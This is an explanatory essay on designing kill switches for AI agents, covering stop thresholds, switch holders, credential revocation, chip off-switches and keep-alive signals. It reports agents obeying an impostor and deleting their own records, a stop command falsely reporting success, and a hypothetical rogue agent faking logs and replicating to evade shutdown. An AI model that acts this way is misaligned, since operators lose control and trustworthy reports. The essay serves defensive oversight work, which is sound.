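Suppose a company's monitor raises 1,000 alarms in a year, of which 50 are real. Within 30 minutes, the responders confirm 30 of the real ones and dismiss 760 of the false ones. They can't settle the other 210, of which 20 are real and 190 are false. The results depend on whether the company waits for its responders and what it does when they are unsure.

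| Rule | Missed stops | False stops | Further actions before a halt, at 20 a minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person reviews, and the agent continues if they are unsure | 20 | 0 | Up to 600 |
| A person reviews, and the agent pauses if they are unsure | 0 | 190 | Up to 600 |
| Every alarm halts the agent, and a person reviews afterwards | 0 | 950 | Almost none |

The numbers are invented, and they overstate how well responders would do by assuming they never mistake a real fault for a false alarm. Green's evidence suggests that real responders sometimes would. An automatic halt wouldn't fully solve this, because the same people might restart a faulty agent. The table also leaves out faults that never raise an alarm. However, the 950 false stops are less serious than they look, since 760 of them end within half an hour.

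Which rule is best depends on the cost of each mistake. If a false stop costs F and a missed stop costs M, stopping is cheaper on average when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds F ÷ (F + M). If pausing the refund agent costs the shop $100 in staff time and annoyed customers, and leaving a faulty one running costs $1,200, the threshold is 100 ÷ 1,300, or about 8%. Only 5% of alarms in the example are real, so the shop should let the agent run while someone investigates. But 20 of the 210 alarms that the responders couldn't settle are real, or nearly 10%, so the shop should pause the agent if the responders are still unsure after half an hour, which is essentially OpenAI's rule.

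For an agent that can delete the customer database, a missed stop might cost $100,000. If a false stop still costs $100, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and the company should halt the agent at every alarm and investigate later. A company may therefore want different defaults for different agents, or even for different tools that the same agent uses.

Stopping by default is a bad rule where the stop itself is dangerous. Pilots report that about one in ten go-arounds (abandoned landings) has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Out of 100,000 approaches, around 4,000 are unstable, and about 3,880 of those continue to a landing. If all 3,880 ended in go-arounds instead, and the one-in-ten rate held, there would be nearly 390 more potentially hazardous go-arounds. Many pilots also consider the current criteria unrealistic. Blajev and Curtis therefore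 propose revising them so that pilots go around only when landing is the greater risk.

### Automatic stops

An automatic stop doesn't wait for a person to decide, so hesitation and fear of blame can't delay it. Industry has long relied on such stops. Perez describes chemical plants that shut down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, and commonly also when power or a signal is lost. Some aircraft have systems that can overrule the pilots to keep the plane within safe limits.

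Those systems act on measurable quantities, as a daily limit on refunds does. A program that has to judge whether a particular refund is honest will make mistakes, as a person would, but faster. An instant kill switch connected to Anthropic's monitoring would not have stopped any of the 20 simulated attacks that the monitoring never caught, or any drift that it did not detect.

Automatic stops can also make people less watchful. In the ISACA poll, 11% said that humans at their organisation intervene only when alerted to a possible problem. Such an organisation will miss whatever its monitor misses, and automation bias makes staff likely to take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well. Attackers can also target the stop itself. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered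 it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

Blajev and Curtis recommend a compromise for aircraft, an automatic warning that leaves the decision to the pilots. They suggest it could be the most effective improvement. It addresses the pilots' main failing, which is not seeing the approach as dangerous. The same warning would help the night clerk, who has half an hour between refunds. It would not have helped at PocketOS, where only an automatic block could have acted within nine seconds.

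## Who inside an organisation should hold the switch, and how many

If the kettle shop gives a switch each to its night clerk, engineer and manager, it still has to decide whether any one of them can stop the refund agent alone or whether two or all three must agree. Bruggeman's advice that several people should know where the switch is doesn't settle this. A fourth holder makes a stop more likely if any holder can act alone and less likely if all of them must agree, so the shop needs to choose a rule before it decides how many people to train.

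### Three rules for three holders

Suppose an alarm goes to all the holders and each of them investigates separately. If the agent is faulty, each decides to stop it with probability p. The binomial formula gives the chance that at least k of the n holders do so:

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n, and each term in the sum is the chance that exactly i people decide to stop.

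Suppose each of the shop's three holders independently acts on a real fault 70% of the time. All three act with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%. Exactly two act with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%, since there are three possible pairs. Adding these, at least two act 78.4% of the time. Nobody acts with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, so at least one acts 97.3% of the time. The same calculation gives the rate of false stops if the 70% is replaced by the chance that a holder wrongly stops a healthy agent, here 2%.

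| Rule | A needed stop happens | A false stop happens | Average cost of mistakes per 100 alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one may stop | 97.3% | 5.9% | $720 |
| Two must agree | 78.4% | 0.12% | $1,310 |
| All three must agree | 34.3% | 0.0008% | $3,940 |

The 70% and the 2% are illustrative, as are the figures reused from the earlier refund agent example: five alarms in every hundred are real, a missed stop costs $1,200 and a false stop costs $100. Requiring agreement almost eliminates false stops, but at these costs it saves less than the extra missed stops cost. If a false stop cost more than about $210, and nothing else changed, the two-person rule would become the cheapest.

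A larger organisation can do better on both counts. If it has six holders and any two of them can stop the agent, a needed stop happens 98.9% of the time and a false stop 0.6% of the time, but all six have to look at every alarm. At the shop, only one of the three holders may be awake. The two-person rule then makes a stop impossible, while a needed stop still happens 70% of the time if any one holder can act. With two awake, the two-person rule requires both to agree, so a needed stop happens only 49% of the time, against 91% if either can act alone.

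### Holders who fail together

The formula assumes that the holders fail independently, which is rarely true. The shop's three holders may all sign in through a login service that is down, depend on an alarm system that has stopped sending messages, or be at the same leaving party.

Suppose a shared cause like this disables every holder 5% of the time. With three holders and the any-one rule, the shop misses a needed stop with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.027, or 7.6%, nearly three times the 2.7% if holders failed independently. Doubling the holders to six lowers this only to 5.1%, and no number of holders will bring it below 5%. Six holders also nearly double the rate of false stops, to 11.4%. Keeping three holders and cutting the shared cause from 5% to 1%, perhaps with a second way to log in, would work much better, since the shop would then miss only 3.7% of needed stops.

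A shared mistaken belief can stop everyone who holds the switch from using it, just as a broken login can. Perez describes a 2014 accident at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, where alarms warned the control room of high pressure. The staff blamed a familiar problem with water collecting in the vent pipes. The real cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. Extra operators with the same experience of those pipes would probably have drawn the same conclusion.

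This is a reason to choose holders who rely on different information. The clerk, who reads the customers' messages, and someone in accounts, who sees the totals, are less likely to be wrong together than two engineers reading one dashboard. Holders who share a source are also more likely to agree on a false stop. If a faulty dashboard makes all three holders think 1% of the time that a healthy agent has gone wrong, the two-person rule gives a false stop 1.1% of the time, about nine times the figure in the table.

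Having more holders may also make each of them less likely to act, if everyone assumes somebody else is dealing with the alarm. Three people who each act 30% of the time stop a faulty agent 66% of the time, which is slightly worse than one person who acts 70% of the time. That drop from 70% to 30% is a guess about how holders of AI kill switches would behave. A simple remedy is to send each alarm to one named person first, and to the next if the first hasn't answered within a few minutes.

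### Escalators, trains and refineries

Older industries have had to decide who may stop a machine, and their answers differ a good deal.

Escalators are the clearest example of an any-one rule, because anyone nearby can stop them. Perez cites an international machinery standard that requires an emergency stop to start with a single human action and to override everything else. The drawback is that people can misuse the button. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. London instead advertises a fine for stopping an escalator without an emergency. But the authorities can only fine people they can identify, and when everybody present can press the button, it may be impossible to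 find out who did.

The passenger alarm on British trains used to simply apply the brakes, but now it does so only when the train is at a platform. Between stations the train keeps moving, and the driver decides whether to stop there or go on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. So any passenger can raise the alarm, but between stations a member of staff has to act on it. Some passengers still misuse it. One operator, Greater Anglia, counted 219 malicious alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

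The weakness of this arrangement showed at Holland Park station in London in 2013. A motor fault filled a carriage with smoke, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them so, and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. At Clapham Common in 2023, around 100 passengers left a train in much the same way. A shop that lets its clerks report a faulty agent but lets only a manager stop it should expect something similar. A clerk who reports bad refunds and hears nothing may try to stop the agent anyway and unplug the wrong thing.

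California's rule for oil refineries, which followed a 2012 fire at Chevron's plant in Richmond, divides the power more finely. The text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations gives every employee, including contractors, authority to refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Every employee may also recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut it down, partly or completely, but only the qualified operator may order the shutdown. The employer must record the recommendations and shutdowns, and answer written hazard reports, including anonymous ones, within thirty days.

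In terms of the earlier arithmetic, many people at the refinery can propose a stop, but only one can grant it. Suppose the operator hasn't noticed the fault and relies on three workers, each of whom recommends a shutdown 70% of the time. At least one will recommend it 97.3% of the time. If the operator then agrees 70% of the time, the stop happens in 0.973 × 0.7, or 68%, of cases. The false-stop rate, worked out the same way, is 0.12%. Requiring any two of three holders to agree gives the same false-stop rate but produces a needed stop in 78% of cases, because it doesn't depend on one particular person saying yes.

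Refineries accept the need for the operator's consent because a sudden shutdown can cause a release or an explosion, and the operator is the person who knows how to shut the unit down. There is little reason to require that consent where stopping is safe.

### Which rule fits an AI agent

Most office agents are more like the escalator than the refinery, and they differ from the escalator in two ways that favour the any-one rule. A software switch can record which account used it, so the shop can trace a prankster, which a transit authority often can't do. It can also offer a milder stop. TechTarget, a technology news publisher, distinguishes a "session quarantine", which suspends one problem task or queue and leaves the agent intact, from a "hard stop", which ends the agent's connections and revokes its keys. Quarantining the refund agent by mistake leaves a few customers waiting, while a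 mistaken hard stop could take an engineer half a day to undo.

It therefore seems sensible to let anyone on duty pause the agent, and to reserve the hard stop for a smaller group who understand its consequences. The pause should hold until someone from that group has reviewed it, so if the clerk pauses the refunds and the manager doesn't answer the telephone, the refunds stay paused. Victorian railways had a similar rule for detonators, the small charges that staff clipped to the rail to warn an approaching train. A driver who heard one explode had to stop and then go on cautiously, and under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, which Perez quotes, the absence of any further signal counted as a danger signal.

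The refinery rule fits agents whose work is dangerous to interrupt, such as managing a hospital's drug orders or a factory's cooling. Even there, a warehouse worker or nurse should be able to recommend a stop, and someone should have to reply. The two-person rule is best for stops that are costly and hard to reverse, when there is time for a second opinion. An organisation can also use both rules for one agent, so that one person can freeze its payments but two must agree before anyone deletes its accounts.

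### Stopping alone, restarting together

If any one of the three holders can restart the agent as well as stop it, an impatient manager can undo the clerk's stop within a minute. Letting any one holder act alone works for stopping because it errs towards safety, but for restarting it leaves the decision to the least cautious of the three.

US rules for offshore oil and gas treat stopping work and resuming it differently. The eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, requires an operator's safety programme to include both a "stop work authority" and an "ultimate work authority". Everyone who sees an imminent danger has stop work authority, according to OSHAcademy, a safety training provider. Under the text of the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, people told to stop "must comply with that direction immediately". Work resumes only when the person with ultimate work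 authority determines that the danger doesn't exist or has passed, and that decision must be put in writing as soon as practicable.

The offshore rule requires a particular person to put their name to a restart, but it doesn't require more people for a restart than for a stop. There is a good case for requiring two people to approve restarting an AI agent. Suppose the agent still has a fault and each reviewer misses it 30% of the time. One reviewer would restart the faulty agent in 30% of cases, but two who check separately and must both approve would do so in only 9%. If each approves a healthy agent 98% of the time, requiring both still gets it running on the first attempt in 96% of cases. The delay is usually tolerable too, because the agent does no damage while it is stopped.

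The two people who hold the switch should have different knowledge, so the shop should pair an engineer with the clerk or an accountant. At least one of them should have nothing to lose if the agent stays off, and that usually can't be the person who promised savings from installing it.

### Training, drills and the night shift

Offshore operators have to train all new personnel in the stop-work procedure during orientation, and to go over it again at every safety meeting. The repetition is more useful than the initial training, because a holder who never needs the switch will forget it. Most of the training should cover when to use the switch, since the pilots in the go-around survey mainly had difficulty recognising the danger. The shop could teach someone to click a button in two minutes, and should spend the rest of the hour on what a bad run of refunds looks like, how it differs from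 a bad batch of kettles, and how much doubt is enough to pause.

Only drills can show how often a holder would really act, and it takes many of them to get a reliable estimate. TechTarget recommends controlled shutdown drills that use distinct failure scenarios, measure the response time and verify that the agent's credentials no longer work. The last check catches cases where the holder presses the switch promptly but the agent keeps its access. If a holder responds correctly in seven of ten drills, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so an organisation shouldn't rely heavily on a single good year.

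Drills are better at revealing shared causes of failure than at measuring how reliable each holder is. If three holders each respond 70% of the time, independently of one another, all three should fail together about once in forty drills. If they fail together four or five times in forty, the failures probably have a shared cause, such as a muted chat channel or the same mistaken idea of what the agent is meant to do. This only works if the drill goes to everyone at once, sometimes at an awkward hour.

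A list of three names doesn't show who is available at 3 a.m. on Sunday. OSHAcademy's *Ultimate Work Authority Requirements* advises that an offshore safety programme should define clearly who is in charge at all times. The shop therefore needs a rota and a named deputy who takes over automatically if the first person doesn't answer in, say, ten minutes. The deputy's account has to work before the emergency. If a manager goes on holiday and leaves the clerk in charge, but takes the only phone that can receive the login code, the clerk can't log in.

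A person who is awake to use the switch may still be too tired or too busy to judge when to use it. The refinery rule requires employers to examine staffing levels, fatigue, the effects of shift work and overtime, and how long each task takes. It also requires a written assessment before an employer cuts staffing or changes the length of shifts for more than ninety days. Companies often install agents so that they can employ fewer people at night, which removes the people who might notice a fault. If the refund agent replaces two of the three night clerks, the shop has changed its kill switch arrangements, even if the software stays the same.

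When nobody suitable is on duty, the organisation can pay for cover, pause the agent overnight, or let it do less. The shop, for example, could set a much lower refund limit after midnight and leave most of the decisions until the morning.

### Blame for a holder without control

An organisation can also name a holder mainly so that there is someone to blame. Perez cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who warn that designers have incentives to keep a person in the loop even when that person has no effective control. The shop might make its clerk responsible for supervising the refund agent, but provide a button that stops only new conversations and leaves approved payments in the queue. The clerk would then be formally responsible for payments that the button could not stop.

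Before blaming the switch holder for failing to stop an agent, a company should have to show that the person saw the evidence and had a working account, permission to interrupt the business and enough time to act. If any of these was missing, the fault lies with whoever designed the arrangement. ISACA similarly suggests that an organisation should be able to say at once who may stop an AI process, when they may do so and how long the stop would take.

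The shop could copy several parts of the refinery rule. The rule names the refinery manager as responsible for compliance, so the duty to have a workable system falls to someone who can pay for one. It also requires employers to check periodically that bonus schemes don't discourage people from reporting hazards. This matters for the shop because a clerk whose bonus depends on how few refund requests are still open at the end of a shift has a good reason not to pause the agent, even if trained to do so. Finally, employers must record each recommendation to shut down, so workers can prove they raised the alarm and operators who declined can be held to account.

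Records also create some risk for holders, since a manager can easily use a log of false stops against them in a performance review. A company that wants people to stop an agent when in doubt has to tell them beforehand that a reasonable false stop will not count against them, and has to keep that promise after the first expensive false stop.

### Orders from an impostor

When more people can stop an agent, a stranger has more people to impersonate. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested impersonation, among other attacks, in *Agents of Chaos*. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make a group of AI agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools, stored memory and messaging services. They had email accounts and could run commands on their own machines. Each had an owner, who set it up and controlled its permissions.

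One researcher asked an agent named Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" on Discord, the chat service the agents used. This failed in the same channel because Discord gives every user a permanent ID, and Ash noticed that the researcher's ID didn't match Chris's.

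The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation, and took the name and the tone of the messages as enough evidence that the researcher was its owner. It obeyed an order to shut down the system. On further orders, it deleted the files that held its memory, its tool settings and the records of its dealings with people, and it reassigned administrative access.

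TechTarget claims that an agent that can ignore a kill switch will do so. Ash had the opposite fault of obeying too readily, which would have looked reassuring in a drill that tested only whether the agent stops when told to.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, so that the agent can check it in every channel. They call this a partial remedy, since it depends on Discord. An agent that also takes orders by email or telephone may have no such ID to check. These agents could also edit their own instruction files, and the impostor got Ash to do so. Someone who fooled the agent once by another route could therefore replace the owner's ID with their own.

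The order may come from another agent rather than a person. In another of the tests, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The document was on a website where the researcher could still edit it, and the researcher later added "holidays" with prescribed behaviour. One of these led Ash to try to shut down other agents. If an agent accepts stop orders from its fellow agents, anyone who can fool one of them can stop it.

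Orders to carry on need checking too. A different researcher pressed Ash to leave the server to make amends for a breach of privacy, and Ash spent over an hour committing to go. The real Chris then told it to stay, and it replied, "Understood. I'll stay." That was the right result, but someone impersonating Chris could presumably have cancelled a genuine stop order the same way.

Perez argues that identifying who is giving the order, checking that person's authority and carrying out the order should all happen independently of the agent. The clerk would log in to a separate control program, which would confirm the clerk's identity and then cut the refund agent's access to payments. No message to the agent, however convincing, would count as a stop order. If the shop has to telephone an outside company that runs the surrounding program, the two need to agree beforehand on how the company will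 recognise a genuine caller.

Strict checks can cause a missed stop. If every stop requires a password, a code from a phone and a manager's approval, losing the phone may leave the agent running all night, and a shared login service brings back the shared cause of failure. The shop can ease this conflict by separating the power to stop the agent from every other power. Most of the damage to Ash came from the deletions and the change of administrator, which the impostor obtained in the same way as the shutdown. The clerk's key should only be able to pause the refund agent, and the shop should keep a sealed backup key in its safe. A thief with the clerk's key could interrupt refunds on a busy Saturday, which might cost the shop money, but couldn't restart the agent, change its instructions or send anyone money.

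## Where a stop can act, from the agent's accounts to the chips

The clerk's key pauses the refund agent, but exactly what stops depends on where in the system the key acts. It might end one conversation, cancel a password or switch off a machine, and a different company may control each. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the possible interventions into levels, from the chips and buildings that power an AI system to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch and may not be the company that made the AI system. Most levels allow both narrow and broad stops. For example, a network owner can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or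 everything in the building.

Anyone ordering a stop therefore has to find out where the trouble is coming from, which switch would end it with the least disruption, who owns that switch, and how to check afterwards that it worked. The kettle shop could answer these questions easily if its agent did everything itself, but they become much harder to answer once the agent has passed work to others.

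### A refund agent with two helpers and a midnight job

Suppose a bad batch of kettles leads to many complaints on a Monday. The refund agent's surrounding program runs on a machine that the shop rents from a cloud company. The agent starts one sub-agent on the same machine to read claims and pay refunds. It starts a second sub-agent on a courier company's system to book collections, and gives that sub-agent a new credential for sending each customer a $10 voucher from the shop's account. The agent also schedules a job with the payment service to pay $40 to each of 25 customers at midnight. The main agent and the first sub-agent use one developer's model, and the second sub-agent uses a different developer's model.

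At 3 p.m., the clerk discovers that the agent misread the refund policy and that the shop owes those 25 customers nothing. The shop has nine hours left to save the $1,000.

### Ending the session

The narrowest stop ends a session, which is one run of the agent. The clerk can usually do this from the agent's screen, and it affects only the customers whose claims are in that session. But work the agent has already handed to a tool may continue.

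Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Khan cancelled a run while one of its tools was busy, then checked whether the tool's action took effect anyway. In every framework, the action took effect in at least one set-up after the software had acknowledged the cancellation. The tests involved no model, so the fault was in the surrounding software, and it affected only the action under way at the time.

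Pausing an agent for approval can fail in a similar way. Five of the frameworks let a programmer require a person's approval before a risky action, but the pause doesn't hold back a second action requested in the same step. If the refund agent asked to pay $150 and send a voucher, the voucher could go out while the clerk was still reviewing the payment. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, all 577 actions in the same step as the pause went ahead, while none of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps did. In Khan's tests with real models, 215 of 1,200 runs let an action through this way, although on more natural tasks the models tended to make one change at a time. Khan's remedy is a separate gate that checks each action sent through it. The gate blocked all the failures in the tests and added about a millisecond per action, but it can't stop an action that bypasses it.

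Coding agents have the same trouble. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that the stop command in Anthropic's Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, while the process kept running. OpenAI's Codex stopped its task properly, and Google's Gemini tool could list background processes but had no command for stopping them. In one test in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a user interrupted a 30-second command and immediately got the message "aborted before completion", but the command still ran to the end and took effect in all three trials. After ending a session, the clerk should check the payment record instead of trusting the message on the screen.

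The shop can only ask the courier's system to stop its sub-agent. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls in several frameworks, including A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents. A2A can only cancel tasks one at a time and doesn't guarantee that a cancellation will succeed.

### Revoking credentials

The shop's administrator or the payment service can revoke the refund agent's credential. The main agent and the first sub-agent then can't make new payments, but both keep running and can still do anything that needs no credential, such as editing files on their own machine. Any other software that uses the same credential also loses access, so if the shop's tills share it, the shop also stops taking payments.

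The courier's sub-agent has its own credential, so it keeps sending vouchers. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, warn that revoking one credential may not cancel other credentials derived from it, permissions that another system has stored, or work that a service has already accepted. The payment service has already accepted the midnight job. It checked the credential then and may not check again before paying.

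A leftover sub-agent can be as dangerous as the agent that started it. In all 45 runs in *Ring-0 by Default*, sub-agents could write outside their assigned folder if and only if their parent could. The shop may not know which credentials to revoke. Agents under test have already obtained and used credentials unknown to their operators, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper about cutting the electricity to AI systems.

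MuleSoft sells a product that uses a combination of these stops. According to Axios, an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it. Axios cites no test of this, and the product can presumably block only the credentials it tracks.

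### Disabling the agent or cutting off its model

Disabling the agent ends all its sessions and prevents new ones from starting. The shop's administrator can do this, and so can the company that hosts the agent if the shop rents it as a service. Every customer with a claim then has to wait. The first sub-agent also stops if the surrounding program keeps a reliable list of what it has started, but the test of Claude Code suggests that some programs don't.

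The developer can go further and refuse to run the model for the shop. The main agent and the first sub-agent then get no new outputs and soon stall, even if the shop's own controls are broken. But the surrounding program is still running with its credentials, and the shop may have set it up to switch to a backup model from another developer. The courier's sub-agent is unaffected because it never used this developer's model. If the shop also uses the model to answer ordinary enquiries, that service stops too.

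Cutting off one customer is a fairly narrow stop, but developers can't always be so selective. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. As Perez recounts, the company couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Global access returned on July 1.

### Blocking the network or removing the power

The shop or the cloud company can block all traffic to and from the rented machine. The program keeps running and may retry its unfinished requests as soon as the connection returns. Anything else the shop runs on that machine also loses its connection, and the shop loses remote control of the agent if the stop order travels over the same network.

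Switching off the machine is more certain, because the program can't run without it. But many cloud services automatically restart a failed program on another machine, so someone has to turn that feature off first. The shop can switch off its own rented machine, but only the cloud company can disconnect the physical hardware, which other customers may be sharing. Stopping the program abruptly can also cause damage.

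Cutting the electricity to the whole data centre is the bluntest stop, and it may not work. Colgan and colleagues describe two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Even if cutting the power worked, it would not help with the midnight payments.

| Stop | Who controls it | Main agent and first sub-agent | Courier's sub-agent | Midnight payments |
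| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End the session | Shop | Main agent halts, sub-agent may run on | Runs on | Go out |
| Revoke the main credential | Shop or payment service | Run on, but can't pay | Runs on | Probably go out |
| Disable the agent | Shop or the agent's host | Halt, if the program tracks its sub-agents | Runs on | Go out |
| Cut access to the model | Developer | Stall | Runs on | Go out |
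| Block the machine's traffic | Shop or cloud company | Run on, but can't reach anything outside | Runs on | Go out |
| Switch off the machine | Shop or cloud company | Halt | Runs on | Go out |

The payment service can now complete the job of paying the 25 customers without the agent. To save the $1,000, the clerk has to cancel the job in the shop's account at the payment service, which might take two minutes. To stop the vouchers, the shop has to revoke the courier's credential separately. Neither step is difficult, but someone has to know that the job and the second credential exist.

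### Why each company can halt only part

The shop knows the refunds are wrong, and it can cancel payments and revoke credentials, but it can't switch off a sub-agent on the courier's system. The developer can stop producing outputs for the shop, but it can't recall a payment instruction that the surrounding program has already sent. The cloud company can't tell a bad refund from a good one. It can switch off the rented machine, but that wouldn't stop the job or the courier's sub-agent, which are both elsewhere.

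The courier could stop the second sub-agent, but the same sub-agent may be booking collections for twenty other shops. Zhu and Wang warn against shutting down everything that an agent has passed work to, because some of it may also be doing authorized work for others. The courier should stop only the work that depends on the kettle shop's authority.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. One organisation may govern every agent in a system, several organisations may share a set of rules, or agents may meet on the open internet under no common authority. The shop left the first situation when its agent passed work to the courier. Its logs did not cover the courier's part of the work, and it could no longer reverse everything by itself.

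Zhu and Wang propose a way to check whether a stop has reached everything. In their scheme, the shop's authority has a version number, and every piece of delegated work is tied to it. To stop the agent, the shop retires version 1, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each outside service then blocks any action that relies on version 1 and reports which actions it had already accepted and what work it had passed on. The shop gets confirmation only when every service has reported and all the handovers match. If any service doesn't answer, the result stays "indeterminate", however long the shop waits.

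With such a barrier, the payment service would reject the midnight job. Zhu and Wang tested 17 cases in software, without connecting any real outside services. An action scheduled earlier still went through when they only cancelled the task or only retired the version number, but not when they added the barrier. The shop can't use the scheme until its payment service and courier adopt it, so for now it should keep a list of every outside service its agent can give work to, with instructions for cancelling the work at each one.

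### Keep-alive signals

All the stops described so far depend on an order reaching the right place. In a keep-alive design, like the chip Mark Nitzberg suggested, the system instead runs only while it receives a regular signal.

The shop could do this with a credential that expires after five minutes unless a control program renews it. Once the shop stops renewing it, the agent keeps its access for at most five minutes, or two and a half on average. At 20 actions a minute, it could take up to 100 more. A one-minute credential would reduce the maximum to 20, but any fault that interrupted renewals for more than a minute would stop an agent that was working properly. Like the threshold for an alarm, the best lifetime depends on how much harm missed and false stops would do.

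Companies can already use short-lived credentials. TechTarget also recommends that an agent lock itself, or drop to a limited mode, when it loses contact with the system that controls it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a version for sub-agents called heartbeat-bound hierarchical credentials. The parent agent has to keep proving that it is running, or its sub-agents' credentials lapse. With these credentials, the courier's sub-agent would lose access to the vouchers soon after the shop ended the main agent, even if everyone had forgotten about the sub-agent.

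A faulty agent that is still running could keep its sub-agents going indefinitely, so it is safer for the control program to approve or refuse each renewal. An expired credential might not stop the midnight job either.

### Off-switches built into chips

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) applies the keep-alive idea to the chips that run AI models, mainly to prevent people from using large numbers of stolen or diverted chips. An "off" signal might never reach a chip in an unknown building with no internet connection, so the chip has to stop by itself when its permission runs out.

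Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each controlling a simple operation the chip needs. When the chip is switched on, a block has an allowance of zero operations. It generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its operation. The owner can't reuse an old licence because the number is new each time.

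Thousands of blocks make the chip hard to unlock, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors. On Nvidia's H100, an AI chip with 80 billion transistors, 10,000 blocks would use only 0.5% of them.

The authoriser is a more tempting target. Someone who stole its key could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups of the key in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use it. A network failure could also prevent licences from arriving, so Petrie proposes licences that last for days.

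That makes the design a poor way to stop a refund agent. An agent taking 20 actions a minute would take 57,600 in two days. The chip also cannot distinguish the agent's work from other calculations, so stopping it would stop everything else that depends on it. Nitzberg's one-minute signal, which Hall reported, would be much quicker, but a two-minute network failure could then shut down a data centre. A delay of days may be short enough to keep stolen chips from being useful for long.

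Petrie has published a design, not a working chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed a quicker route through firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. It inferred from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 already had the most important security features for this. However, an owner could still stockpile licences and keep the chip running after the authoriser stopped issuing them. A milder variant, in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), would let a chip without a licence keep running at reduced capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects that manufacturers would have to add licensing to future hardware, probably because a law or treaty required it.

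Chip switches are also a political problem because they give whoever holds the key power over other people's computers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) wants the US government to fund research on controls in chips, but cites the Clipper chip as a warning. That chip, designed by the National Security Agency, had a back door for government officials and severe security weaknesses. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, supporters of a draft US law on chip security have avoided requiring kill switches, and the draft would prohibit features that disable a chip without due process.

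### A copy on unknown machines

All the stops in the kettle example depend on somebody knowing where the parts are. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable. Stopping a system worldwide would be almost impossible.

Whether the developer can stop a copied agent depends on what was copied. If only the refund agent's surrounding program is copied to an unknown machine, it still needs the developer's servers for every output, and the developer can cut off the account it uses. If the copy includes the model, it needs nothing from the developer. This can happen when a model is stolen or when its developer has released it for anyone to download. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect the places that could run a dangerous system to be smaller and harder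 to spot than those that could have produced it.

Colgan and colleagues give an example in which a medium-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and creates more credentials for itself, so nobody has a complete list to revoke. The developer has no control over the adapted agent, and the firm sees nothing wrong because the agent sends it false logs. But the machines are still in a known place, so the data centre's operator could switch them off. Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power makes most sense in a case like this.

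They also acknowledge that it probably won't work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it. Suppose each copy starts another every six hours, and responders need eight hours to find and stop one. Every copy then leaves at least one successor, so the responders never finish. Vermeer has studied whether other AI agents could track down and disrupt a rogue system, but this is speculative.

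The victim of an attack can still use the switches it controls. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion in July 2026 without knowing whose agents were responsible. A website can also block an address that sends suspicious requests, though this is less useful if the agent looks like an ordinary customer or keeps changing its address.

### KILLBENCH: stopping a stranger's agent with words

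An outsider's one other way to reach an agent is through the text it reads. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested whether a website could halt a malicious agent by including a message on a page. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, has 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as collecting personal details, harassment and looking for security weaknesses. They worded the requests to get past a model's usual refusals and ran everything on test websites.

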